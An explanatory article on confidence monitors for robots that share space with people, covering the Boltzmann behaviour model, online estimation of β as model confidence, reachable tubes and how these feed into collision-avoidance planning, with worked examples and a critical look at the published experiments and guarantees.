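# Confidence monitors that detect when a robot's model of human behaviour is wrong

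## What does it mean for a robot's model of a person to be wrong?

Robots that share space with people, such as drones, household arms and self-driving cars, often plan their movements using a human behaviour model, a rule that assigns probabilities to a person's next actions given the situation and a guess at what the person wants. No such rule covers everything people do. A confidence monitor is software that compares the person's actions with the model's predictions while the robot runs, and makes the robot more cautious when the two diverge. The core papers on these monitors date from 2018 to 2023.

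*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) crossing a room in which a person is walking. The drone's model assumes she is heading for a known spot by the shortest route, so it puts nearly all the probability along a straight line. She steps around a coffee spill that the drone has no way to detect. Her detour is a series of very unlikely steps under the model, and if the drone keeps relying on the straight-line prediction, it may fly into her path. The model has her destination right but doesn't include the spill that explains her detour.

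### Why robots predict people at all

The drone in this example flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 metre per second. A robot that much slower than the people around it cannot wait until someone is close and then dodge. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering robots through crowds, also starts from the premise that a robot must anticipate where people will go as well as keep clear of where they are now. Anticipating this is hard partly because people react to one another, so prediction errors change with the crowd and its surroundings.

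If a robot does without a model and guards against every movement that a person is physically able to make, the region she could reach is often so large that no path to the robot's goal is certain to be safe (Bajcsy, 2022, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*). In the example, the drone has to stay inside a box with a floor 3.66 metres square. If the person starts in the middle and may walk in any direction, she could be anywhere but the corners after two seconds, and anywhere in the box after 2.6 seconds.

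A robot in this position stops or shuffles back and forth instead of getting on with its task. Roboticists call this the frozen robot or freezing robot problem, after a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which overly cautious predictions for several people together block every path. It also repeats an older argument that even perfect predictions of each person would not solve the problem if the robot had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a navigation method designed to reduce freezing, likewise describes some freezing as hard to avoid in dense crowds unless people cooperate.

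Recent simulations support this. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested ORCA, a standard algorithm that looks for velocities that will avoid collisions if the robot and its neighbours each do their share of the dodging. In an arena three metres square, it reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs with 11 pedestrians and 74.8% with 21. It also spent more of its time at or near a standstill as the crowd grew, even though the simulator gave it every pedestrian's true position and velocity. A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained in the same arena stood still less than 1% of the time at every density, so the crowd alone did not force the robot to stop. A confidence monitor should therefore help with freezing caused by needlessly wide predictions, but not with all freezing.

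Among real people, though, a temporary stop is a safer failure than a collision, as *TASC* (2026) cautions. The paper's learned controller for service robots rarely ran out of time, but it had a collision rate of 17.4% with ten simulated pedestrians. Its designers had penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision.

The alternative is to rely on a model. If the model predicts that the person will probably walk straight to her goal, the drone can use the rest of the room. Control engineers describe the choice as a trade-off between safety and liveness, the ability to keep making progress. Fisac and colleagues let designers decide how much risk is acceptable, and in their own system the planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 1%. But that prediction depends on the model of human behaviour, so when the model is wrong, the predicted probability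 is wrong too, and the planner can't detect the error from its own calculations.

### The Boltzmann model

The drone's model belongs to a family known as Boltzmann models, in which a person chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value to them:

$$P(u \mid x;\, \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{\beta\, Q(x,\tilde{u};\theta)}}$$

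The person's current state is x, which for someone walking is her position on the floor, and u is an action, such as a step in some direction. The symbol θ stands for what the robot assumes she wants, in this case to reach a particular spot. Q(x, u; θ) is the value of taking action u now and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the drone's model, this is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance then left to the goal. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions ũ open to her and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β, which is zero or greater, sets how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities.

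Suppose that the person is three metres from her goal and can take a one-metre step toward it, to the left, to the right, or back. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Toward the goal | Left (and the same for right) | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 57% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | about 0.0009% | practically 0 |

At β = 0, the value has no effect and every action is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best action approaches 1. A robot with β fixed at 10 would assign a probability of about nine in a million to a step to the left, such as the one around the coffee. With β at 0.05, the step would not be surprising, but the robot could predict almost nothing about where she is going.

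Most earlier work interprets β as the person's rationality. But a woman who walks around a puddle of coffee is perfectly rational, and the fault is in a model that cannot account for her behaviour. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose a more practical interpretation of β as model confidence, which the robot estimates from what the person does.

Bajcsy traces the formula to econometrics and mathematical psychology, as a special case of Luce's choice rule, under which the chance of picking an option is its weight divided by the summed weights of all the options. The same form comes out of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a person's objective from examples of their behaviour. Many objectives can fit the same examples. A common remedy is to list some features of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, and consider only probability distributions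 over trajectories that match the average features of the examples. One then picks the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Bajcsy derives this distribution, which is an exponential of a weighted sum of the features, so a feature that nobody listed, like spilled coffee, has no weight in it. The formula thus rests more on a decision to assume little about people beyond the listed features than on a discovery about how they choose.

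### Noise, uncertainty and misspecification

A robot rarely knows θ for certain. It has a hypothesis space, which is the set of goals or preferences it can attribute to a person, and a belief, which is its current probability distribution over that set. After each action the person takes, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then divides the products by their sum so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the action better.

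Suppose a room has two doors, A and B, and both are in the robot's hypothesis space. A person walking to door A may drift a little to either side. This is random variation, or noise, and a moderate β allows for it. If the person has only just set off, either door is possible. This is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and a few more steps will usually settle it. But if the person is walking to a window that is not in the hypothesis space, the model is misspecified, because no setting of its parameters describes the behaviour well. (Setting β to zero doesn't count, since the model then predicts nothing.) An obstacle the robot hasn't seen or a motive missing from its model can cause the same problem. Fisac and colleagues mention someone searching for a misplaced object, or pacing while on the phone.

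The robot's belief does not show that both hypotheses are wrong, because Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the hypotheses and so preserves only their relative probabilities. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between the doors, and the person's first step toward the window had a probability of 0.001 under door A and 0.0001 under door B. Both hypotheses gave the step a very low probability, but the update still gives door A a probability of 91%, because the step was ten times more likely under door A. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09 would have given the same 91%. After ten such steps, the odds for door A are ten billion to one, and the robot is almost certain of a goal that the person does not have.

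A belief that stays spread out is not a reliable warning either. Even odds between the doors can mean that the person is walking midway between them, or that the person's movement has nothing to do with either door. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. To check this, the robot needs something like an extra "none of these" hypothesis, which must also assign probabilities to actions. A low β can serve as this hypothesis because it spreads the probability over everything the person might do.

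Noise and misspecification can be hard to tell apart in practice. A single step to the left looks like noise, but five steps that all veer the same way suggest misspecification, because noise should cancel out. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise when some hypothesis explains the latest input fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the hypothesis space gets richer. Their only remedy is to collect much more input, which can show that no single hypothesis fits all the actions even if each action fits some hypothesis. A robot about to cross someone's path may not have time to collect that much input.

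Building a bigger model is not enough to solve the problem either. A richer hypothesis space still leaves things out, and a robot that keeps refitting its model to the last few seconds of behaviour risks overfitting to chance details of those seconds. Both papers make this argument, and it seems right. But it does not establish that large models trained on a great deal of human behaviour are wrong often enough to need a monitor, which is an empirical question.

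A robot can be wrong about what a person wants it to do, as well as about how the person will move. In the main example of Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's hypothesis space does not include a preference for staying close to the table, so the robot treats the push as evidence for some other preference. The model is misspecified in the same way as in the spilled coffee example, but the consequences are different. The drone may hit someone within seconds, so it should leave more room. The arm learns the wrong preference and keeps acting on it, so it should learn less from the push.

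### Safety controllers and reachable tubes

A robot can avoid collisions without relying solely on its model of human behaviour. Many robots have a nominal planner, which pursues the task, and a separate safety controller, which overrides the planner when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. Bajcsy gives the example of a small vehicle steered by a neural network that uses camera images. The network drives well most of the time but sometimes turns too sharply near a chair. The safety controller intervenes only when the vehicle reaches the edge of the region where it might be unable to avoid the chair, and then steers it away.

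Engineers compute such regions either in advance or while the robot is running. One of the two kinds that matter here is the forward reachable tube, which contains every state a person could occupy within a time horizon, given a set of allowed actions. For someone stepping out of a shop, the three-second tube is all the pavement she could reach within the next three seconds. A robot that stays out of the whole tube won't collide with her as long as she takes only allowed actions, but it is also the most likely to freeze.

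A backward reachable tube is computed backward from the collision. It contains every joint state of the robot and person from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a collision within the horizon, given the actions the person is allowed to take. Bajcsy gives the example of a car leaving a garage near rubbish bins, where some positions are so close to the bins that no steering or braking can prevent a collision. If the bins are replaced by a child on a scooter, the tube grows because the child may ride toward the car.

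The backward tube is usually less restrictive because it accounts for the robot's ability to brake or swerve. Its standard form still assumes that the person will do anything physically possible to cause a crash, which Bajcsy considers too pessimistic for most encounters. Assuming a smaller set of possible human actions shrinks the tube and gives the robot more freedom to carry out its task. But deciding which actions to leave out again requires a model of human behaviour, and if the person takes one of those actions, a robot outside the tube may still be unable to avoid her.

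## How does a robot measure its confidence in the model?

A robot that plans around only some of the actions open to a person needs to estimate, while it is running, how far it can trust the model used to select those actions. Fisac and colleagues do this through the coefficient β of the Boltzmann model. Their robot keeps a belief over several possible values of β and updates it after every action the person takes. An action that was probable under the model shifts the belief toward higher values of β, which narrows the robot's predictions, and an improbable action does the opposite.

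### Why read β as confidence?

Renaming β from rationality to model confidence changes how the robot gets its value, but not the formula. Rationality suggests a stable trait of the person, which an engineer could estimate once from recorded data. Confidence depends on the model and the situation as well as the person, so it can change within seconds. The woman in the coffee example departs from the model near the spill and matches it again afterwards. Bajcsy therefore treats β as a hidden quantity that varies over time and that the robot has to keep estimating.

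A surprising action may reflect a poor decision by the person or a gap in the model, and the formula cannot distinguish between the two. Bajcsy argues that the cause is mostly a gap in the model.

The older reading of β is still common. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that helps a person steer toward a goal updates only its belief about the goal and treats β as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns AI systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It calls β the rationality parameter and notes that standard methods fix it to represent the overall noise in human feedback. It proposes altering β to give less weight to unreliable judgements, but β still describes the quality of the person's choices.

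Values of β from different papers are hard to compare. β multiplies an action's value, so a β of 2 with distances in metres becomes 0.02 with distances in centimetres. Papers can also differ on whether a high β means more or less confidence in the model. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), an infinitely large β makes every acceleration equally likely, so a high β means that the robot ignores its model.

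### The update, step by step

The robot starts with a short list of β values, because a belief over every possible β would take too long to update in real time. It usually gives each value on the list an equal probability. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values on a logarithmic scale, where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. This puts more of them at the low end, where a small change in β alters the predictions most. Bajcsy later uses only five values and still reports a clear improvement over a fixed β.

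The robot then measures the person's positions and works backward through its model of human motion to find the action that led from one position to the next. For someone walking, two successive positions give her direction and speed. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that this works only with motion models in which the observed states determine the action, a requirement that earlier papers had not stated.

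Next, the robot uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely the action was under each β on the list, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b^{+}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\, \beta, \theta)\; b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat{\beta}} P(u \mid x;\, \hat{\beta}, \theta)\; b(\hat{\beta})}$$

Here b(β) is the belief before the action and b⁺(β) is the belief after it. The sum in the denominator runs over all the values β̂ on the list.

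Before the next action, the robot mixes in some of its starting belief b⁰:

$$b_{\text{next}}(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\, b^{+}(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b^{0}(\beta)$$

Bajcsy treats the model confidence β as the hidden state in a hidden Markov model, so the robot cannot observe it and it may change between observations. At each time step, β keeps its value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise takes a new value drawn from the starting belief. She chose this rule for its simplicity, since nobody has a model of the factors that the robot's model of the human leaves out. The rule gives recent actions more weight than old ones, and a larger ε makes the old ones lose weight faster. If the robot stops receiving observations, its belief about β gradually returns to the starting belief.

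Finally, the robot predicts where the person will go. For each β, it starts from her current position and uses the Boltzmann formula to assign a probability to each position she could reach in one step. It repeats this from each of those positions, step by step, up to the time horizon. It then averages the predictions for the different values of β, weighting each by the current probability of that β.

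### A worked example

Suppose a person stands 4 metres west of the spot the robot assumes is her goal. She can step 1 metre north, south, east or west. As before, an action's value is the negative of the sum of the step length and the distance left to the goal after the step. The robot's list contains only two values of β, 0.1 and 2, each with a starting probability of 0.50. For now, there is no fading.

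A step east leaves 3 metres to go, so its value is −4. A step north or south leaves √17, or about 4.12 metres, for a value of −5.12. A step west has a value of −6. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities for her first step:

| β | East | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

She steps north. That step had a probability of 0.086 under β = 2 and 0.248 under β = 0.1, so the new belief in β = 2 is

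$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.086}{0.50 \times 0.086 + 0.50 \times 0.248} \approx 0.26$$

The robot has to recalculate the values from her new position. Another step north would leave √20, or about 4.47 metres, and has a probability of 0.057 under β = 2 and 0.242 under β = 0.1. If she takes it, the belief in β = 2 falls to

$$\frac{0.258 \times 0.057}{0.258 \times 0.057 + 0.742 \times 0.242} \approx 0.08$$

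If her first step had been east instead, the belief would have risen to 0.813 / (0.813 + 0.277), or about 0.75.

The predictions for her next step spread out as the belief in β = 2 falls:

| Steps seen so far | Belief in β = 2 | East | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 12% |
| One north | 0.26 | 41% | 19% | 23% | 17% |
| Two north | 0.08 | 31% | 22% | 26% | 21% |

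After she takes two steps north, the robot gives each direction a probability of roughly 25%. Part of the change comes from her new position, but a robot that kept β at 2 would still give a step east a probability of 69%.

Averaging the predictions from both values of β gives surprising actions a higher probability than predicting with the average β. The mean of the two values at the start is 1.05, and a robot using that number would give a step west a probability of 7%, compared with 12% in the table. The robot also averages over whole paths, with β constant along each one. At the start, this gives a probability of 37% that her first two steps will both be east. Averaging afresh at every future step would give only 30%, because it would not account for the fact that someone who follows the model on one step is likely to follow it on the next.

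The values on the list affect how quickly confidence falls. If the high value were 10 instead of 2, a single step north would cut the belief in it from 0.50 to about 0.00005, while a step east would raise it only to 0.78. A robot with a very high β on its list will abandon that value after one unexpected step, but a longer list may include less extreme values it can use instead.

The calculation also treats each step as a separate random draw, although a person walking around an obstacle makes one decision that produces several steps. Bajcsy lists this assumption as a limitation of the method. She expects the confidence estimate to compensate for some of the resulting error, but also to make the predictions overly cautious.

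### What fading changes

After only two steps, fading makes little difference. If ε is 0.1, the belief in β = 2 falls to 0.084 after the second step north, instead of 0.075. Fading matters much more when the person has behaved as expected for a while.

Suppose the same person began 14 metres west of her goal and took ten steps east, then turned north 4 metres short of it. Without fading, the odds in favour of β = 2 reach about 38,000 to 1 by the time she turns. After two steps north, the robot still gives β = 2 a probability of 0.9997, and she would have to take seven steps north before it fell below one half. With fading at ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.97 when she turns, 0.81 after one step north and 0.46 after two.

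Fading lets confidence fall quickly when the model suddenly fails after a long run of good predictions, and lets it recover after a detour. But it also keeps the robot from ever becoming fully confident. With ε at 0.1 and even starting odds, the belief in β = 2 cannot exceed 0.95 just before a new observation, however well the person has matched the model. Raising ε makes the robot react faster, but it also makes the robot's predictions wider during ordinary walking.

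Other methods also discard old evidence. The highway paper suggests using only the previous couple of time steps. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) compares a person's movements with the predictions of several candidate models of her behaviour, and accumulates the errors with a forgetting factor, which gives older errors less weight. Its tests simulate a person and a robot controlling a system together. Lu and colleagues reset the belief to uniform whenever a person leaves a goal. This suits someone who has finished one errand and begun another, but a detour halfway across the room would not trigger the reset.

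### When the goal is also unknown

So far the robot has assumed a single goal. If there are several, or if other parameters θ of the model are uncertain, the robot can keep a joint belief over every combination of β and θ:

$$b^{+}(\beta, \theta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\, \beta, \theta)\; b(\beta, \theta)}{\sum_{\hat{\beta},\, \hat{\theta}} P(u \mid x;\, \hat{\beta}, \hat{\theta})\; b(\hat{\beta}, \hat{\theta})}$$

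This can change the meaning of the same behaviour completely. Return to the person 4 metres west of her supposed goal, and add a second possible goal 4 metres north of where she stands. There are now four combinations of β and goal, each with a starting probability of 0.25. After two steps north, without fading, the beliefs are:

| | Eastern goal | Northern goal |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
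| β = 2 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The total belief in β = 2 has risen from 0.50 to 0.83, whereas with only the eastern goal it fell to 0.08. The robot has inferred that she is heading north and that its model describes her well. If her first step had been south, which neither goal explains, the belief in β = 2 would have dropped to 0.18. So the joint update lowers confidence only when no listed goal explains what she does.

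The table also shows why the robot should not keep separate beliefs about β and the goal. The probability that β = 2 is about 0.90 if she is heading north but only 0.08 if she is heading east, and separate beliefs would lose this connection.

A joint belief is practical when θ has few possible values, such as a handful of destinations, or whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. When θ has too many possible values, Fisac and colleagues suggest a "bootstrapped" version that needs less computation. The robot keeps a single running estimate of θ and updates only its belief about β, treating that estimate as correct. Their drone handles a person's walking speed this way, using a running average of recent measurements.

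With this shortcut, the robot can mistake a bad estimate of θ for a bad model. In the example, a robot that currently estimated her goal to be the eastern one would lose confidence as she walked north, even if switching to the northern one would have explained her steps. After it switched, its belief about β would still reflect the steps it had judged against the wrong goal, until fading and new observations corrected it. Fisac and colleagues make some use of this weakness by treating a fall in confidence as a cue to re-estimate θ, so the robot doesn't have to do so continually.

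### Running the update fast enough

Updating the belief takes little computation, since it involves one probability for each combination of β and θ. Prediction takes much more, and the amount grows with the number of β values, goals, actions and future time steps. The original method works on a grid of possible positions, which limits it to simple models of motion.

Lu and colleagues replace the full grid calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles. The computer samples a β and a goal for each particle from the current joint belief, then moves the particle forward with actions sampled from the Boltzmann model. The belief stays fixed during this look-ahead, so the robot does not predict how its confidence will change as it sees more. A graphics processor moves all the particles in parallel.

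With five β values, ten goals and 96 possible actions, the system took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor to predict one person's movement ten steps ahead, or about 125 predictions a second. Lu and colleagues describe this as a 300-fold speed-up, but they compare it with uncompiled code on an ordinary processor, which took 2.5 seconds. Compiled code on that processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself made prediction roughly 29 times faster. In a real room with five people and 21 possible goals, the system still made 11 predictions a second, slightly faster than the robot replanned its path.

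Even with fast predictions, Lu and colleagues had to decide which movements to predict. When several people were in the room, the predictions covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so they ruled out fast movements for anyone the camera saw standing still. They also observed near-misses with people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and actual behaviour. β should detect such mismatches, but the near-misses show that a robot can update its confidence many times a second and still leave people too little room.

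People moving near each other also affect one another's movements. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, leave these interactions out of the model and keep a separate confidence value β and a separate belief about the goal for each person. They expect confidence to fall when the interactions matter, and the predictions to widen as a result. In their demonstration with two people and two drones, the predictions became more uncertain as the people stepped around each other and narrowed again once they had passed.

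## How does a robot plan its path around people with that confidence?

The averaged prediction gives the drone a map of the floor for each future moment, showing the probability that the person will be at each spot. The planner that Fisac and colleagues built looks for a route to the drone's goal that avoids the spots where the person is likely to be. Confidence affects the flight only through these maps. When confidence falls, the predictions widen and some routes that were open become too risky.

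### Allowing for the drone's own errors

A planner that produces new routes several times a second needs a simple model of flight. This planner treats the drone as a point that can change its velocity instantly, up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and a gust can push it off course, so it never follows its route exactly. A route that just misses a person may therefore still end in a collision.

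Engineers often deal with this by adding a safety margin based on a rule of thumb. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates the margin before the flight. It treats following a route as a game of pursuit. The planned point moves in whatever way makes it hardest to follow, and the wind blows in the worst direction, up to an assumed maximum strength. The drone follows as well as its physics allows. The largest gap that can open between the drone and the planned point is the tracking error bound. Solving the game also produces a controller that keeps the drone within that bound.

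Because the game assumes the route that is hardest to follow, the bound holds for any route the planner chooses. This drone's motion in each direction is independent of the others, so the bound is a box around the planned position. Bajcsy notes that the calculation generally grows exponentially with the number of variables in the detailed flight model, but models that split into independent parts are much easier to handle.

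### Checking a single point

The drone counts as having collided with a person if it enters a square 0.3 metres wide centred on them, at any height. The planner widens this square by the size of the tracking box and centres it on the drone's planned position. A box 0.2 metres wide, for example, would give a square 0.5 metres wide. The planner then adds up the predicted probability that the person will be inside the widened square when the drone is due there. If the total exceeds 1%, it rejects every route that passes through that point at that moment.

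If the prediction is right, this total is at least as high as the actual risk at that moment, because it counts every position in which the person could touch the drone somewhere in its box, although the drone will be in only one part of the box.

The earlier example shows how confidence changes the planner's decision. A person stands 4 metres west of her supposed goal, and β is either 0.1 or 2. The planner is checking a point 2 metres behind her, which the drone would reach two steps from now. Suppose the widened square covers only that point, so she would have to step west twice to be in the way. The probability that she does so is 5.1% under β = 0.1 and 0.02% under β = 2. If the robot's belief in β = 2 is 0.97, the weighted average is about 0.2% and the planner accepts the point. If the belief is 0.46, the average is 2.8% and the planner rejects it. The decision changes at a belief of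 about 0.81.

### From one moment to a whole route

The designers want to limit the chance of a collision at any time along the route. Calculating this chance exactly would require considering every path the person might take. If the person has four choices at each step, there are more than a million possible ten-step paths, which is too many to check in real time.

A simple shortcut is to treat each moment as independent. If the risk is 0.8% at each of ten moments, the risk for the whole route is then 7.7%. If the planner checked ten times as often and found the same 0.8% each time, the figure would rise to 55%, even though the flight hadn't changed. Bajcsy rejects this shortcut as too pessimistic, because someone who is out of the drone's way now will probably still be out of its way a fraction of a second later. Adding up the risks also makes planners overly cautious and can leave them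 with no acceptable route, according to *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020). According to the same paper, methods that work in separate time steps give estimates that depend heavily on the length of the step.

Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment as the estimate for the whole route:

$$P_{\text{route}} \approx \max_{\tau}\; P(\text{person inside the widened square at time } \tau)$$

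In the example, the formula gives 0.8%, which is correct if the ten moments all depend on the same event, such as the person stopping on the drone's route and staying there. If they instead correspond to ten different walks, each crossing the route at a different time, the formula still gives 0.8%, even though the chance that she takes one of those walks is 8%.

The formula uses the chance of meeting her at the riskiest moment, which can understate the chance of meeting her at some point on the route. But the tracking box overstates the risk at each moment, so Bajcsy calls the result a lower bound of an upper bound. It could be above or below the true risk, though Fisac and colleagues accept that it errs toward optimism.

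They reply that the drone keeps updating its predictions and replanning, so it does not have to commit to a route it once judged safe. If the danger grows, the estimated risk should pass the limit before a collision, and the drone can change course.

This is reasonable when the drone has room and time to move, but it is not a proof. At its top speed along one direction, the drone needs 0.6 seconds to move 0.15 metres, which is half the width of the original collision square. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers 0.6 metres in that time. The drone also needs another acceptable route. Bajcsy and colleagues leave "recursive feasibility", a guarantee that a robot with an acceptable plan now will still have one when it next replans, to future work. Without that guarantee, replanning reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

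More recent planners can directly limit the risk of collision over the whole route. The planner in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) draws random samples from the predictions, each containing a complete path for every person nearby. It removes some of the most restrictive sampled paths and looks for a route that avoids the rest. The guaranteed limit on the risk depends on the number of samples, which the designers choose beforehand.

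In simulations with a mobile robot and a self-driving car among pedestrians, this planner produced faster routes than planners that limit the risk at each moment separately, while still meeting the risk limit. The method accepts predictions of any shape, so it could presumably use those from a confidence monitor. It runs in on the order of ten milliseconds, so computing speed is no longer a compelling reason to consider only the riskiest moment.

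### What the guarantee covers

The 2018 paper claims that its routes are "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), says they are collision-free "to a good approximation", which is closer to what the mathematics supports.

The guarantee about the drone's own motion is stronger than the one about the person. The drone will stay inside its box whatever the person does, as long as the flight model is accurate and the wind stays within the assumed limits. The guarantee about the person depends on how accurate the prediction is. If she does something unexpected while the robot's confidence is still high, the true risk may be far above 1%. De Groot and colleagues say their planner's guarantee likewise applies to the predicted probabilities and not necessarily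 to what people really do.

The guarantee also leaves out sensor errors, because the method assumes that the robot knows exactly where it and the person are. In the laboratory, an infrared motion-capture system measured positions about 235 times a second. A later paper on the tracking method, *FaSTrack* (2021), still lists sensing errors as future work.

The method also assumes that the person does not react to the drone and expects it to avoid her. Fisac and colleagues consider this realistic for small drones that should disturb people as little as possible, such as ones monitoring a building. The drone may benefit if people step aside, but its plan does not depend on their doing so.

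The 2026 system by Lu and colleagues is less strict. It runs without FaSTrack, and its planner applies a large penalty once the collision probability reaches 10%, instead of rejecting every point above 1%. In one version, if the planner finds no collision-free path, the robot keeps following its previous one. Lu and colleagues suggest adding a method such as FaSTrack to prevent the near-misses they observed. That would help when the robot strays from its route, but it would not correct a wrong prediction of where someone is going.

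### The test on recorded walks

To find out whether adapting β improves the flight, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a drone. There were three settings, with 16 walks in each:

- **Complete model:** the person walks straight to a goal that the drone knows.
- **Unseen spill:** the goal is the same, but the person has to walk around a coffee spill that the drone does not know about.
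- **Unknown goal:** the person walks to two known goals and then back to the start, which is not on the drone's list of goals.

For each walk, they compared a drone that adapted β with one that kept β at 0.05 and another that kept it at 10. All three used the same planner and tracking controller. They measured safety by the shortest horizontal distance between the drone and the person, and efficiency by the time the drone took to reach its goal.

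| Setting | Shortest distance with adaptive β | Travel time with adaptive β |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar to both fixed values | No clear penalty |
| Unseen spill | Greater than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either fixed value |
| Unknown goal | Similar to both fixed values | Several seconds shorter than with either fixed value |

The spill case is the best evidence for the method, because adapting β improved both safety and speed. With β fixed at 10, the drone kept predicting that the person would walk straight ahead and came dangerously close when she turned. In the unknown-goal case, adapting β improved only speed. When the model was complete, it did no apparent harm but had little benefit.

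The behaviour of the drone with β fixed at 0.05 is harder to explain, because its constant low confidence in the model should have made it slow but safe. With the complete model it did about as well as the others, and with the spill it came closer to people than the adaptive drone did. Wider predictions alone evidently don't make the flight safer.

The comparison does not show that adapting β is better than choosing a good fixed value, because it tested only two extreme fixed values and not a moderate one, such as β = 1, or one chosen to fit recorded walks. The people in the recordings also could not react to the simulated drone. This isolates the effect of the drone's behaviour on distance, but someone walking near a real drone might have stepped aside or stopped. Lu and colleagues report that people in their experiments often adjusted their movements to the robot.

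Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a walking person. In the example with the spill, the drone with adaptive β corrected its course slightly when the person turned. With a low fixed β, the drone made sudden, large detours. These flights show that the whole system can run in real time, but they are demonstrations and do not provide a second set of measurements.

### When wide predictions stop protecting people

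The journal version links the predictions to the person's forward reachable set, which contains every position she could be in at a given future moment. (The forward reachable tube combines these sets up to the time horizon.) Under the Boltzmann model, any finite β gives every position in the set a nonzero probability. If the limit on collision risk were zero, the planner would therefore have to avoid the whole set at each moment, apart from small errors due to the grid. With a limit above zero, it can use part of the set, and how much depends on β.

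Bajcsy, whose thesis includes this work, compares the areas where the predicted probability is at least 1%. These areas cover a few positions toward the goal when β is 10, and much more of the reachable set when β is 0.05. The adaptive predictions usually fall in between. As the person turned to avoid the spill, the adaptive predictions widened considerably but were still skewed toward her goal, so the drone could remain cautious without discarding all of the model's information.

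The comparison also shows a weakness of a fixed limit. As the robot predicts further ahead, the reachable set grows and the same total probability is spread over more space. The probability at each position can then fall below 1%, which the planner treats as acceptable. Suppose someone in a large open space walks at up to 1 metre per second and is equally likely to be anywhere within reach. After two seconds, the chance that she is in a particular square 0.5 metres wide is 2%. After about 2.8 seconds it drops below 1%, and from then on the planner could send the drone anywhere, even though she could be anywhere within reach.

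This may partly explain why the drone with β at 0.05 came closer to people than expected. But neither paper tests this explanation, and the walls of a small room restrict how thinly the predictions can spread. Bajcsy concludes that designers should match the limit to the time between plans. A robot that replans less often has to rely on predictions further ahead, so it needs a lower limit.

The journal paper also applies the prediction method to a simulated car driven by a person. When the car swerves around a pothole missing from the model, the predictions widen near the pothole and then narrow again. When the car turns onto an unmapped road, confidence falls as soon as the turn begins. These examples show that the method isn't restricted to pedestrians, but they test only the predictions, because no other vehicle plans a path around the car.

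### Several robots and several people

Bajcsy and colleagues extended the drone system to several robots and people in a framework called SCAFFOLD. To combine the risks from different people, each robot treats their movements as independent:

$$P_{\text{any}} \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - P_i)$$

Here Pᵢ is the probability of a collision with person i at a particular moment, and N is the number of people. If two people each pose a risk of 0.6%, the combined risk is about 1.2%. A planner with a limit of 1% would reject the point, even though it would accept it if only one of them were there. The risk for the whole route is still the highest risk at any single moment.

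The robots avoid one another by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first robot plans around the people and any fixed obstacles, then sends its route and tracking error bound to the others. Each later robot treats the routes of those before it as moving obstacles. This is much easier than planning for all the robots together, but it depends on fast and reliable communication, and delays would require larger margins.

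In the laboratory demonstration with two drones and two people, the system predicted the people's movements two seconds ahead. When the predictions widened as the people stepped around each other, the drones left more space, and one waited for a person to pass. Each drone replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds.

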